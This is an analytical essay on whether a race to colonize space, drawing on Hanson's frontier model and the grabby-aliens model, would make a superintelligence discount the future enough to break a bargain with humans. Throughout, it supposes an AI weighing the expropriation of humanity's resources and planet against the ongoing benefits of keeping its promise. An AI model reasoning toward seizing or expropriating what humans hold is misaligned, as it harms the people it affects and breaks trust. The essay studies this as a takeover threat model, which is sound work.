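# Burning the Cosmic Commons: Would a Race to Colonize Space Make a Superintelligence Too Impatient to Spare Humanity?

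## Why a race could turn a patient agent against a bargain

A commons is a resource that many parties can use and none of them owns, such as the fish of the open sea. Each user keeps everything it takes but bears only part of the damage, so together they tend to take more than any of them would have wanted. The stars and planets beyond Earth are also a commons. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), argued that if settlers spread through space without coordination, competition will select leaders who use what they find to stay ahead.

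That argument bears on whether rivals could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, break a promise it would otherwise have kept. Suppose it has promised to leave humans their property and the planet they live on. In return, it gets something every year, such as goods that humans make or the trust of other agents who watch how it treats weaker parties. Humans cannot punish it if it breaks the promise. Meanwhile, rivals are expanding and will claim whatever it does not.

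Take the rivals away and there is a respectable case that it would hold to something like the bargain. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagined an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which humans own and produce. The humans can neither punish the AI nor flee from it. In each period it can seize everything, or it can levy a tax that leaves humans enough reason to go on producing. Seizing pays more at once, but afterwards humans produce less, for good. So the AI weighs one large gain against a long run of smaller losses, and a patient enough AI settles for the tax. (This is harsher than a promise to leave property alone. Thompson's AI never pays for what it can tax.)

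Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because software can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. That seems right, but a short life is only one reason to hurry, and in the model the AI's patience is a fixed number that rivals cannot change. In another version of the model, rivals help humans, who can move part of their production to a gentler AI's territory, so the local AI has to hold back. Thompson did not model a race between AIs for resources that late arrivals will not get.

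### The effective discount rate

An agent's effective discount rate is the yearly rate at which delay lowers a benefit's value to that agent, whatever the cause. At 5% a year, a benefit due in one year is worth about 95% of the same benefit today, and one due in fifty years is worth about 9%.

An agent can have a high discount rate without preferring sooner to later for its own sake. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" for the narrower liking for immediate over delayed satisfaction. The distinction goes back at least to the Scottish economist John Rae, whom the paper quotes. Rae observed in 1834 that sailors and soldiers spend freely, and that people who do the same in unhealthy climates live economically once they move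 to a healthy part of Europe. The move leaves their characters unchanged but makes them more likely to live to enjoy their savings.

Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* likewise treats pure time preference as one input among several, and the standard framework it surveys allows that input to be zero. So an AI could give no weight to timing itself and still have good reason to value a benefit in a million years less than the same benefit now. Three such reasons matter here.

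One source of impatience is that an AI can use the resources it has now to build more. If its stock of machines grows by 7% a year, the stock doubles in about ten years, so a delivery that arrives ten years late has to be twice as large to make up for the wait. This source of impatience lasts only while the AI has room to grow.

A patient agent might also hurry because a rival could claim a star system first. If there is a 2% chance of this each year, each year of delay reduces the expected value of setting out for that system by about 2%. The same calculation applies to the chance that a rival destroys the AI or whatever made the bargain worth having.

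Resources can also drift out of reach with no rival involved. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and this creates an event horizon, the greatest distance that light leaving now could ever cover. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia chapter, notes that most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of one tiny patch of sky, already lie beyond it. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the horizon at 16.5 billion light-years and the number of galaxies inside it at about 20 billion. Some three galaxies cross it every year, and nothing sent after them from here can ever arrive. (Gravity holds our own small group of galaxies together, so these stay within reach.)

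In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) raises the idea of a "grand strategy of haste", since each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach. He answers that the relative loss is what counts, and that it is about one part in five billion a year. This figure assumes the standard cosmological model, in which expansion keeps accelerating. If that model is badly wrong, there may be no horizon beyond which galaxies are unreachable, which would leave even less reason to hurry.

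When these causes act independently, their rates roughly add. An AI with no time preference, a growth rate of 3%, a 2% yearly risk of losing out to a rival and Ord's rate of drift has an effective discount rate of 5.00000002%. The growth and rivalry figures are invented, but nearly any plausible values would be far larger than the rate of drift. If a superintelligence has reason to be impatient about space, it is almost certainly because of growth or rivals.

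Frederick and colleagues object to the habit, which began with the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937, of combining every motive into a single discount rate, because different considerations apply to different choices. The objection has some force for an AI too, so we should judge a bargain by the discount rate that applies to what it provides. A rival's advance makes later deliveries of fuel and metal less useful to a racer, but it is much less clear that it makes later conversation with humans less valuable, if the AI values that.

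### The patience condition

Suppose keeping the bargain brings the AI a benefit of *b* every year, without end, and breaking it brings a gain of *D* at once. Breaking it here means expropriation: taking the resources that humans hold, or the planet they live on. With an effective discount rate of *r*, next year's benefit is worth *b*/(1 + *r*) today, the following year's *b*/(1 + *r*)², and so on. The whole endless series adds up to *b*/*r*. Keeping the bargain therefore pays as long as

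*b*/*r* ≥ *D*.

The patience threshold is the highest rate at which this still holds, which is *r* = *b*/*D*.

Suppose expropriation is worth 10 and the bargain yields *b* = 0.5 a year. The AI then prefers expropriation if its discount rate *r* is above 0.5/10, or 5% a year. At 4%, the bargain is worth 12.5 and the AI keeps it. At 8%, the bargain is worth only 6.25 and the AI expropriates. If *b* grows each year, the bargain's value is the first year's *b* divided by the difference between *r* and the growth rate.

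*D* and *b* both measure differences in value to the AI, not in tonnes of material. *D* is how much more the AI gets now by seizing everything than by keeping the bargain, minus what it loses by carrying out the seizure. *b* is what it gives up in each later year by breaking the deal. With these definitions, the condition is the same as the one in Thompson's model of the AI that humans cannot escape. In that model, *D* is the gap between seizing and taxing in the first period, and *b* is the gap between the yearly tax and the little that the AI can still extract from people who have lost everything.

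The formula matters only if *b* is not zero, and some writers think it is zero. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* considers a deal in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for a share of the universe. According to its page *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, the AI probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake. Another page, *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, adds that humans cannot tell an AI that will follow through from one that will not, so they treat both alike, and an AI gains nothing by being the kind that follows through.

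This is a strong argument against relying on gratitude for a past favour, but it does not apply to benefits that continue after the AI has matured, which are what *b* measures. Thompson argues that human labour provides such benefits. Even if the AI could make zinc better than people can, it gains by leaving the zinc to them because its computing power has more valuable uses. But if machines on the same land would yield more than the tax does, the AI loses nothing in later years by clearing the humans away, however patient it is. A race makes a difference only when the bargain benefits the AI every year, but by less than it would gain at once from expropriation.

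In that middle ground, a race can push the AI toward breaking the bargain in two ways. It can raise *r*, by making growth more urgent or by adding a risk of arriving late. It can also raise *D*, because metal, energy and factory sites that were merely convenient become more valuable if they let an AI launch sooner or send more craft than a rival. In the example, suppose the AI's rate is 3%, below the threshold of 5%. If the race doubles the rate to 6%, the AI breaks the bargain. If the rate stays at 3% but the race raises the value of expropriation from 10 to 25, the threshold falls to 2%, and the AI breaks the bargain even though it is as patient as before.

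*b* may not stay constant while this happens. An AI with rivals may need human help more than one without, or may need a reputation for keeping its word. In Thompson's version with several AIs, humans can flee to neighboring rivals, so the local AI loses more from seizure. Whether competition hurts humans on balance therefore depends on what the AIs are competing for. AIs competing for human output have a reason to treat humans gently, but that reason may become very weak if they are competing for the stars.

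### Home, frontier and alien races

Three kinds of competition could have these effects. In the home race, the rivals are still on Earth or in the solar system. They might be AIs built by different companies or states, each trying to outgrow the others or to be the first to send craft to other stars. In the frontier race, settlers who share an origin compete for the next unclaimed place. In the alien race, civilizations of separate origin compete for the space between them.

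Nothing travels faster than light, and the energy a craft needs rises without limit as it nears that speed, so a late starter cannot always catch up by using more energy. A craft that leaves for a star 1,000 light-years away at 99% of light speed takes about 1,010 years. A pursuer that leaves the same place eleven years later would arrive second even at the speed of light. A lone settler would lose almost nothing by waiting those eleven years, given how slowly the galaxies recede, but a settler with a rival on the way could lose the star.

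The speed limit also makes ownership hard to police. Hanson assumes that an unclaimed "oasis", a place with usable resources such as a star system, goes to whoever lands there first, because a prior claim seems hard to enforce against craft that travel at a large fraction of light speed. A message telling them to stop would travel only slightly faster than they do.

The prize is so large because a self-replicating probe can land, mine local material and build more craft like itself. Hanson calls such a probe a seed. A seed settles an oasis, and the colony there grows and eventually sends out seeds of its own. If each colony founded just two others, 37 doublings would give more than 100 billion colonies, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way on the lower estimates. So an agent with enough time needs only a few working seeds to start.

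If a handful of seeds is enough to win, a racer may want very little of what the humans own, and *D* stays small. If winning requires sending more or faster seeds than rivals, the racer may want a great deal of it. How much is worth burning depends partly on how far each seed flies. Sandberg's *Space races* contrasts Hanson's picture, in which short hops mean many generations and ample opportunity for evolutionary pressure, with a plan for long-range settlement that has few generations and uses limited resources. But that plan was not designed for speed, so it does not settle what racers would do.

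Alien rivals may be too far apart to compete. By Ord's figures, two civilizations that both set out now could compete for the same galaxies only if they are less than about 33 billion light-years apart, twice the distance to the event horizon. Within that range, the border between them depends on when each one started and how fast it moves, so the one that waits ends up with less. A civilization may have to decide whether to wait without ever having seen its rival, whose light might not have arrived yet.

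A race can also shape the outcome without changing any agent's calculation. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes futures in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Its historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, and over thousands of years of fighting for territory it took over nearly everywhere. Assadi suggests that space settlement could go the same way, and that agents who want resources for anything other than copying themselves and claiming more space could gradually lose out. Hanson similarly argues in *The Great Filter* that settlers who travel too slowly or linger too long "become outnumbered by others".

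In that story, patient settlers make up less and less of the population at the front, even if no settler decides to become impatient. But humans live at the origin, so selection among distant settlers endangers humans only if the impatient ones come back, or if the superintelligence at home has to match their pace.

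## The case that the frontier selects for haste

Hanson wrote the 1998 paper to help astronomers decide what signs of aliens to look for. He complained that most of them relied on hunches about how advanced societies behave. Some assumed that life fills every niche it can reach. Others expected long-lived civilizations to be peaceful and slow to expand, because the warlike ones would have destroyed themselves. Hanson thought he could predict how settlers at the frontier would live without knowing what they wanted when they set out. If settlement goes on long enough and nobody controls it, the settlers at the front will be the ones who moved fastest, which greatly limits how they can live. His equations also imply an effective discount rate for those settlers.

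### What the model assumes

Besides first-come ownership of oases, Hanson assumes that colonists want different things, or come to over time, and that each colony is free to act on its own preferences. He also assumes that offspring resemble their parents closely enough that a fast lineage tends to stay fast.

This competition also needs time to work. Seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighboring oases, but each flight crosses only a small part of the region that settlers eventually fill, so settlement takes many generations. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and everyone has the same designs, so colonists who fall behind cannot catch up by inventing a better seed. He finds this plausible for a distant future when people know physics well and have already tried most useful designs.

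Hanson returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), a chapter for general readers about life a million years from now. There he adds that neighboring oases gain little from developing together. On Earth, economies of scale have often helped people far behind a frontier compete well with those on it, and his argument would be much weaker if the same were true in space. He also assumes that conquering a settled oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth, so colonists look for empty ones. Finally, he assumes that resources used to make and launch seeds are not quickly available for anything else. Without this assumption, colonists would still race, but the race would not use up resources.

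The argument's weakest point may be that it needs many generations. *The Great Filter* describes a scenario in which colonists send ever faster and riskier probes on ever longer journeys for a chance to be first. If one flight could cross a galaxy, selection would act on only a generation or two in that galaxy. The 2008 chapter rules this out by assuming that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage, and that the quickest way to go very far is to stop often and rebuild. Those assumptions are guesses about engineering, because nobody knows how long a seed could survive between the stars.

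### Why slower settlers drop out

If two lineages leave the same star together, and one averages 40% of light speed including stops while the other averages 39%, then after 100,000 years the faster lineage is 40,000 light-years out and the slower one is 1,000 light-years behind. The slower settlers may be richer and happier, and may even have decided that winning was not worth the sacrifice. But the faster lineage had first choice of the oases along the way, and none of the slower settlers is at the frontier.

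Hanson writes that slower strategies "have, by definition, fallen behind". That is close to a tautology. The argument gets its force from repetition, because a small difference in speed that hardly matters over one hop decides who is at the front after hundreds. The winners of each stage also get the best resources for the next.

The kind of colonists who set out affects how close the survivors come to the fastest possible way of life. Some colonists might inherit fixed habits, such as launching thirty years after landing. Selection could then find a habit that works well on average, but these colonists would adapt poorly to a crowded region or an unusual star. Others might want above all to win the race, and they would work out the best strategy for themselves. Hanson thinks that, over enough generations, starting with just one or two colonists of this second kind could bring the survivors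 close to the fastest way of life.

*Against the Empire* (2008) draws the opposite lesson from the same scenario. If humans can see the danger this early, advanced civilizations presumably saw it early too and would probably have committed to some other path. On this view, Hanson's scenario is nearly a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism. But such a commitment works only if it binds everyone who is able to leave. If 99% of settlers decline to race, the frontier will consist of the other 1%.

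Cooperation among some of the settlers might not slow the race either. Wei Dai, who had commented on Hanson's paper, suggested that if whole regions cooperated, only their borders would be under pressure for speed, and their interiors might stay relatively untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a mailing-list reply, Hanson doubted this would last long, but he granted that it would take a model to find out. By 2008 he thought an intense race might even select for close cooperation within "threads", because it would make the colonists faster. Threads are lines of related colonies that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis.

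### The fastest speed a lineage can sustain

A colony has to decide how long to grow before it launches, how far and how fast to send its seeds, and how sturdily to build them. At the leading edge every oasis ahead is empty, so the strategy that wins is the one that moves a lineage outward fastest without letting it die out. Let *x* be the distance from a colony to its offspring, and *T* the time from the landing of one generation to the landing of the next. The colonists' problem is to make *x*/*T* as large as possible, subject to

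*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* · *A*(*bx*)) = 1.

Here *v* is a seed's speed in flight, so the flight takes *x*/*v*. The rest of *T* is *s*, the time the colony spends at its oasis. *R*(*s*) is the stock of resources the colony has built up after time *s*, minus what it used on launching equipment. *C* is the amount of resources needed for one seed, so the colony launches *R*/*C* seeds.

On average, a colony must launch *A* seeds for one to survive the flight. *A* rises with distance and with *b*, which measures how dangerous each light-year is for a seed of that speed and build. (This *b* is unrelated to the yearly benefit of a bargain.) *G* is therefore the number of surviving offspring a colony can expect.

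If *G* were below 1, the lineage would shrink with every generation and vanish from the front. Suppose instead that each colony at the leading edge left two surviving offspring. Some colonists could then launch a little earlier or aim a little farther out. They would lose more seeds, but as long as each colony still left more than one survivor, their numbers would grow while they pulled ahead and became the new leading edge. This stops only when colonists have traded every spare survivor for speed, leaving an average of one surviving seed per colony.

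Hanson compares this to plants, which may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up and reproduces. It makes no difference whether a colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion. Colonies at the front can grow enormously rich, yet their number does not increase, because the losses in flight cancel the growth at the oases. (That holds for a flat front. When the front curves outward, colonists go slightly slower so that enough seeds survive to fill the larger volume ahead.)

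With losses this heavy, making seeds sturdier greatly reduces the number needed. If every light-year is equally dangerous, halving the danger reduces that number to its square root. Hanson calculates that a million seeds that are twice as penetrating would then be as effective as a trillion plain ones.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The functions and figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from Hanson. Let *R* = (*s*/*s*₀)^*k*, *A* = *e*^(*bx*) and *C* = 1, where *s*₀ is the time a colony needs to gather enough resources for one seed and *k* sets how steeply its resources rise. With *k* = 6, doubling the stay multiplies the resources by 64. The formula for *A* makes every light-year equally dangerous.

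Setting *G* to 1 gives *bx* = *k* ln(*s*/*s*₀), which ties the length of the hop to the length of the stay. The time a lineage takes per light-year is then

*T*/*x* = 1/*v* + (*b*/*k*) · *s* / ln(*s*/*s*₀).

With *v* held constant, only the last term depends on the colonists' choice. It is smallest when ln(*s*/*s*₀) = 1, so the best stay is *s* = *e* · *s*₀, where *e* is about 2.718, and the best hop is *x* = *k*/*b*.

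Take *s*₀ = 10 years, *b* = 0.1 per light-year and seeds that fly at half the speed of light. The colony grows for 27 years and then launches about 403 seeds toward oases 60 light-years away. The flight takes 120 years, and on average one seed survives it. One generation takes 147 years, and the frontier advances at about 0.41 times the speed of light, written 0.41*c*. Colonists who stay for a shorter or longer time make slower progress, even if they choose the best hop for their stay:

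| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Length of hop (light-years) | Frontier speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11 | 24 | 0.382*c* |
| 20 | 64 | 42 | 0.403*c* |
| 27 | 403 | 60 | 0.408*c* |
| 50 | 15,625 | 97 | 0.397*c* |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 138 | 0.367*c* |

Colonies that leave too soon can send seeds only short distances, so their descendants have to stop more often. Staying too long lets them send seeds much farther, but the extra distance doesn't make up for the wait. A lineage that stays a century at each oasis moves only 10% slower than the fastest one, but after 100,000 years it is about 4,000 light-years behind.

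The penalty for generosity is smaller still. If a colony spends half of its resources on something other than seeds, such as comfort or art, and adjusts its stay to about 30 years, its lineage moves only about 2% slower. But the selection argument depends on which lineage is ahead, however small the lead. Over 100,000 years, or nearly 700 generations, the generous lineage falls about 900 light-years behind.

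### How impatient the frontier is

Hanson's equation 9 gives the rate at which frontier colonists discount a delay. Suppose a seed lands one year late at an oasis near the leading edge. Its colonists can still get their own seeds to the planned destinations on time if they cut their stay by a year, but they lose the last year of growth and so have fewer seeds to launch. The value of landing at a given place therefore falls each year at the rate the colony is growing when it launches its seeds.

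In the illustration, a colony's resources grow at a rate of *k*/*s*, which at launch is 6/27.2, or 22% a year. This rate compounds continuously, so delaying by a year removes about 20% of the value and delaying by ten years removes about 89%. The colonists mind the delay because they want descendants near the front, and those who start late have fewer of them.

The figure of 22% comes from invented inputs, and it depends heavily on how long a colony needs before it can send out its first seed. The rate is 0.22% a year if that takes 1,000 years, and over 200% if it takes one year. We should expect frontier colonists to be extremely impatient if machines can turn an asteroid into a working shipyard within months, but much more patient than a human investor if this takes millennia. Hanson's papers do not settle how long it would take.

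An agent that discounts the future at 22% a year would keep a bargain with humans only if it gained more each year from the bargain than a fifth of what it could gain at once by seizing their property, and few bargains would be that good.

However, the rate applies only to benefits that arrive at a fixed place. Hanson argues that, far from the origin, settlement may spread outward as a wave that keeps the same shape. Only a colonist's position relative to the wave matters there. In the illustration, a landing one year later and 0.41 light-years farther out is worth exactly as much as the original one, because the wave moves 0.41 light-years in that year. His Result 7 is that colonists have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the wave.

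Colonists who would not wait ten years for a delivery to a distant oasis behind them might therefore invest in a 10,000-year project, provided its results reached the front when it finished. Hanson suggests that this might matter for research, although research has no role in his own model because its technology never improves.

The distinction affects what humans could usefully offer. Goods shipped from Earth would have to outrun the wave to reach its front, so a racer of this kind would discount them steeply. Information sent by radio would travel faster than the wave, so it might keep its value despite arriving late, if the racer had any use for it. It is hard to say what information that would be, since a mature superintelligence probably needs no technical advice from humans.

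Colonists also become somewhat more patient as they fall behind. Bad luck or a slightly mistimed landing puts some of them among oases that others have already taken. Each generation after that waits longer to launch, until growth at its oasis has slowed further. Since the discount rate equals the growth rate at launch, it falls too. But if seeds face at least some danger in every light-year and cannot exceed some top speed, colonists in the wave will not tolerate growth below some positive rate, so the discount rate cannot fall below that rate either.

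(The illustration does not extend to these stragglers. When every light-year is equally dangerous, the model implies that seeds in a crowded region should always fly on instead of landing. If they all did that, none would ever land, which Hanson calls a nonsensical result. Behind the front, his model needs the danger to rise during a flight.)

The 2008 chapter describes colonists who fall behind as risk-seeking. They are willing to give up a moderate speed for a chance of going much faster or much slower, since only a long shot could return them to the front. Colonists who gave up too easily would leave few descendants near it.

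None of this makes a superintelligence on Earth discount the future at the frontier rate. It would do so if it wanted what frontier colonists want or cared about its own descendants winning the race. Hanson attaches the same two conditions when he applies the model to the first colonists to leave home.

### Why racers would not leave home at once

Hanson's model implies that a racer should wait to launch its first seeds, even once it can build them. In his Result 2, if every light-year is equally dangerous, colonists at the leading edge launch nothing until growth at their oasis has started to slow. Result 9 extends this rule to the whole traveling wave.

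A colony deciding when to launch is like an investor deciding when to cash in. As long as its machines multiply faster than the value of a launch falls with delay, a machine that stays and builds more machines will yield more than a seed launched today. Once growth slows to that rate of decline, the discount rate, the colony puts almost everything into seeds and launches nearly all of them together. If growth is still speeding up, it is too early to launch, because a wait that was worthwhile last year is even more worthwhile this year.

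Growth on Earth has sped up over the very long run. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson estimates that the early human population doubled every 250,000 years, the farming population every thousand years, and the industrial economy every fifteen. He thinks another such jump could come within this century and cut the doubling time to two weeks. Racers with frontier preferences would stay in the solar system while growth sped up and leave in earnest only after it began to slow.

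This delay is not much comfort for humans. While a racer waits, it builds with whatever nearby resources support the fastest growth, so its effective discount rate is the growth rate at home, which may be far higher than any at the frontier. This period could be short, because an economy that doubled every two weeks would become about 70 million times larger in a year and soon run into the limits of one solar system. But a bargain has to last through that period before the patience that might follow can help sustain it.

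Hanson is cautious about this application. The model leaves out technological change and risk aversion, which he thinks are especially important to include at the start of settlement. A colonist with only one solar system cannot spread its risk the way a million colonies can.

### What burns and what survives

The rule for when to leave also determines what colonists leave behind. In the illustration, they launch when growth drops to 22% a year, or doubling about every three years. Under this growth cutoff, they have no reason to stay for a resource that would take longer than that to double their capital. Hanson suggests that collecting most of a star's light, or extracting much of its mass, would take too long to be worthwhile for a racer.

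He compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling to charcoal and ash while "leaving slow-burning trunks mostly untouched" and sparing an occasional sapling. The model puts an upper limit on the fraction of oases that colonists ever occupy, because as a region fills up, a seed becomes too likely to find its target taken.

Some early readers took the image to mean that nothing useful would be left, and one asked what could be used up, given that settlers would hardly destroy atoms of phosphorus. Hanson answered in *Burning Cosmic Commons* (1999), another post to the mailing list, that settlers would use up whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. If seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, for example, the wave might leave a system with plenty of asteroids and few comets. Most of what lies behind the front would still exist, but it would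 not help anyone get ahead.

The model could explain why the sky looks empty. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that matter near each star intercepts less than 1% of its light. This is puzzling if advanced settlers passed through long ago and used everything they found, but less puzzling if they took only the resources that supported fast growth and hurried on. The model also predicts a visible "wall" of fresh activity at some distance, a shortage of fast-growth resources near us, and perhaps some abandoned equipment. When Hanson wrote, no one had looked carefully enough to confirm these predictions or rule them out. He acknowledges a simpler explanation of the empty sky, which is that no such wave of settlers has ever come this way.

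Hanson's paper is weaker evidence that a race would waste the cosmos than its title suggests, because he never estimates what fraction of the resources would be burned. His results concern rates of growth and movement, and they are consistent with losing nearly everything of value or only a tiny part of it. The loss depends on how much of a star system's usable matter and energy can support fast growth, and on how much of the rest remains usable afterwards, which is disputed.

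Slower settlers could also come later and use what the first wave passed over. Hanson says that leaving them out is perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis, and in the mailing-list post he readily accepted that there might be a second, third and fourth wave. He offers one calculation, in which a second wave that starts from the same origin and moves at 79% of the first wave's speed has reached about half as much volume at any given time, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. A much slower wave reaches far less, but given enough time it still gets to any particular star. The first wave's haste may therefore delay the patient use of a place without preventing it.

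The model also assumes that colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences. That may be wrong, because selection for speed is strongest at the front, and a lineage with no real chance of returning there could drift toward other aims or settle down. Hanson lists preference drift as a subject for later work. Such drift matters a great deal for the settled region as a whole, because most of its volume eventually lies far behind the front.

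In the 2008 chapter, Hanson gave his assumptions, taken together, at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. Multiplied together, those figures imply only that he expected the assumptions to describe at least 0.25% of those descendants. He described this as his best guess about another part of spacetime, and he neither welcomed the prospect nor warned against it. Because the 5% chance covers all the assumptions at once, including a failure to coordinate, he could still have thought that an uncoordinated race, if one began, would very probably select for speed.

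One of those assumptions is that our descendants will still have seen no sign of aliens close enough to hinder them. Settlers in the model compete only with others from the same origin, and the 1998 paper sets aside the possibility that they meet an oncoming wave of settlers from elsewhere.

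## The case that distant alien rivals make delay costly

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models a universe in which a few civilizations become "grabby". A grabby civilization expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and stops only where it meets another. No new grabby civilization can start inside its territory. If our descendants have rivals like these, competition with them raises a superintelligence's effective discount rate by the share of space it loses for each year it waits.

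The model simplifies earlier ones by the physicist S. Jay Olson. Olson (2016), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations at cosmological distances*, lets civilizations appear at random points and grow as spheres, like bubbles in water that is starting to boil. The fraction of space still empty at time *t* is

*g*(*t*) = exp(−∫ *f*(*t*′) *V*(*t*′, *t*) d*t*′),

where *f* is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear in each unit of volume, and *V* is the volume that one starting at *t*′ would fill by time *t*. The integral gives the average number of spheres that would cover any given point. If that number is 1, about 37% of space is still empty.

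Olson (2017), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, gives reasons to expect a civilization that has filled its galaxy to keep expanding. It has already shown that it can travel between stars and wants distant resources, and crossing to the next galaxy differs mainly in taking longer. With self-replicating craft, even a mild preference for expansion at one of its hundred billion star systems would be enough for the expansion to continue.

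### Three numbers and where they come from

Olson derived the timing of new civilizations from estimates of when Earth-like planets formed. Hanson and colleagues used a simple power law instead, which leaves three numbers to estimate: the exponent, the birth rate and the speed of expansion.

The power comes from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter assumed that life must pass several "hard steps" to produce a civilization, each so improbable that it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing all *n* steps within a time *t* then rises as *t*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

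On the rare planets that complete all the hard steps, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left out of a habitable window of about 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps. But life appeared within about 0.4 billion years of Earth becoming habitable, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate for the power and 3 to 12 as the plausible range, though two gaps in one planet's history are thin evidence for these figures.

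They estimate the birth rate from the date of our own arrival. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical of where and when grabby civilizations start. The present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is then roughly a random draw from those starting dates. This works even if humans never expand, just as someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, without actually jumping.

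Because we see no grabby civilizations, Hanson and colleagues conclude that, if they exist, they probably expand at more than half the speed of light. In the model, such civilizations hold a third to a half of space at the dates when new ones typically start, so slow expanders should fill large patches of our sky. Fast ones are hard to see because they arrive soon after their light does. If a civilization starts a billion light-years away and expands at 90% of light speed, anyone here has only about 110 million years to see it before it arrives, compared with 9 billion years at 10% of light speed.

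Their main reason for believing in such civilizations is that humans seem to have arrived early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, and under the power law advanced life is much more likely to appear on planets with more time. They calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years. Grabby aliens would explain our early arrival, because once they have filled space, no one can arise in an empty universe as we did.

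On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

### Why this might justify haste

The strongest argument for haste is that we permanently lose whatever aliens reach first. In Hanson's frontier race, slower settlers from the same origin could still use what the racers had passed over. They could not do this beyond an alien border, because in the grabby model a region never becomes empty again once a civilization holds it.

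A civilization also can't safely wait until it sees a rival. Ord points out that a rival expanding at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance to us when we can first detect it, and one expanding at 90% of light speed has covered 90%. A rival could also hide by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light from that activity could no longer reach anyone outside its eventual territory, and a patient one might lose little by doing so.

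The calculation below implies that each year of delay gives up between 75,000 and 2 million stars, even though Hanson and colleagues assume an average of 100 million stars per galaxy, which is low compared with other estimates. An agent that valued every star equally would have a reason to hurry that no human economy could match in absolute terms.

### What a year of delay costs

Suppose two civilizations expand toward each other at the same speed *v*, through space that is not itself expanding. They would meet after *T* years if ours left now. If ours leaves Δ years late, a gap of *v*Δ remains between the two fronts at year *T*. Each front covers half of that gap, so the border ends up *v*Δ/2 closer to our home.

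Without the delay, the border would have been *vT* away, so we lose a fraction Δ/(2*T*) of the radius. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so for a short delay the fraction of volume lost is three times as large:

fraction lost ≈ 1.5 Δ/*T*.

This formula does not come from Hanson and colleagues, but it can use their meeting times:

| Time until meeting | Volume lost per year of delay | Delay that costs 1% |
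|---|---|---|
| 6 million years | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40,000 years |
| 200 million years | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 million years |
| 2 billion years | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 million years |
| Never (no aliens) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50 million years |

The 6 million years in the top row is an unlucky case, since only 1% of first meetings come that soon in the faster of two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues tabulate. The bottom row uses Ord's figure for cosmic expansion alone.

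For an agent that values space in proportion to its volume, the loss per year is also an effective discount rate. If the AI would meet alien rivals in 200 million years, the rate is 0.00000075% a year. If nothing else made the AI impatient, it would keep a bargain with humans even if each year's benefit were only one part in 130 million of what it could gain by expropriation. That gain might be large if seizing human resources let the AI leave sooner, but its discount rate would barely change.

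The formula treats the border as equally far away in every direction. But the first meeting happens on one side and others follow, perhaps much later, so using the time of the first meeting tends to overstate the loss. A border that runs at a slant to our path moves by more than *v*Δ/2, which pushes the formula toward understating the loss. Unequal speeds do not change much either. The factor of 1.5 rises to 2 against a rival twice as fast as we are, and never exceeds 3 however fast the rival is.

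Cosmic expansion makes the early years of a journey slightly more valuable than the later ones. On a map that keeps each galaxy at a fixed position, a craft moving at constant speed through its surroundings covers less of the map each year, because the real distances between galaxies keep growing. A one-year delay therefore loses the year in which the craft would have covered the most. This increases the loss from delay by less than 1% if the meeting is 200 million years away, and by about 7% if it is 2 billion years away.

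Hanson and colleagues also leave open whether civilizations might fight after they meet. If the older one always won and took everything, a year's delay could make us lose all our territory, but only if we would otherwise have been older by less than a year. That would be extremely rare, because starting dates in the model differ by hundreds of millions of years or more.

### Delay in an empty universe

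If there are no aliens, delay loses only the galaxies that drift beyond the event horizon, about one part in five billion a year. Ord finds almost the same proportional loss for any speed between 2% and 100% of light speed, since slower craft can reach fewer galaxies to begin with. A billion-year delay would lose about 20% of the reachable galaxies. After about 150 billion years, nothing beyond our own small group of galaxies would be reachable.

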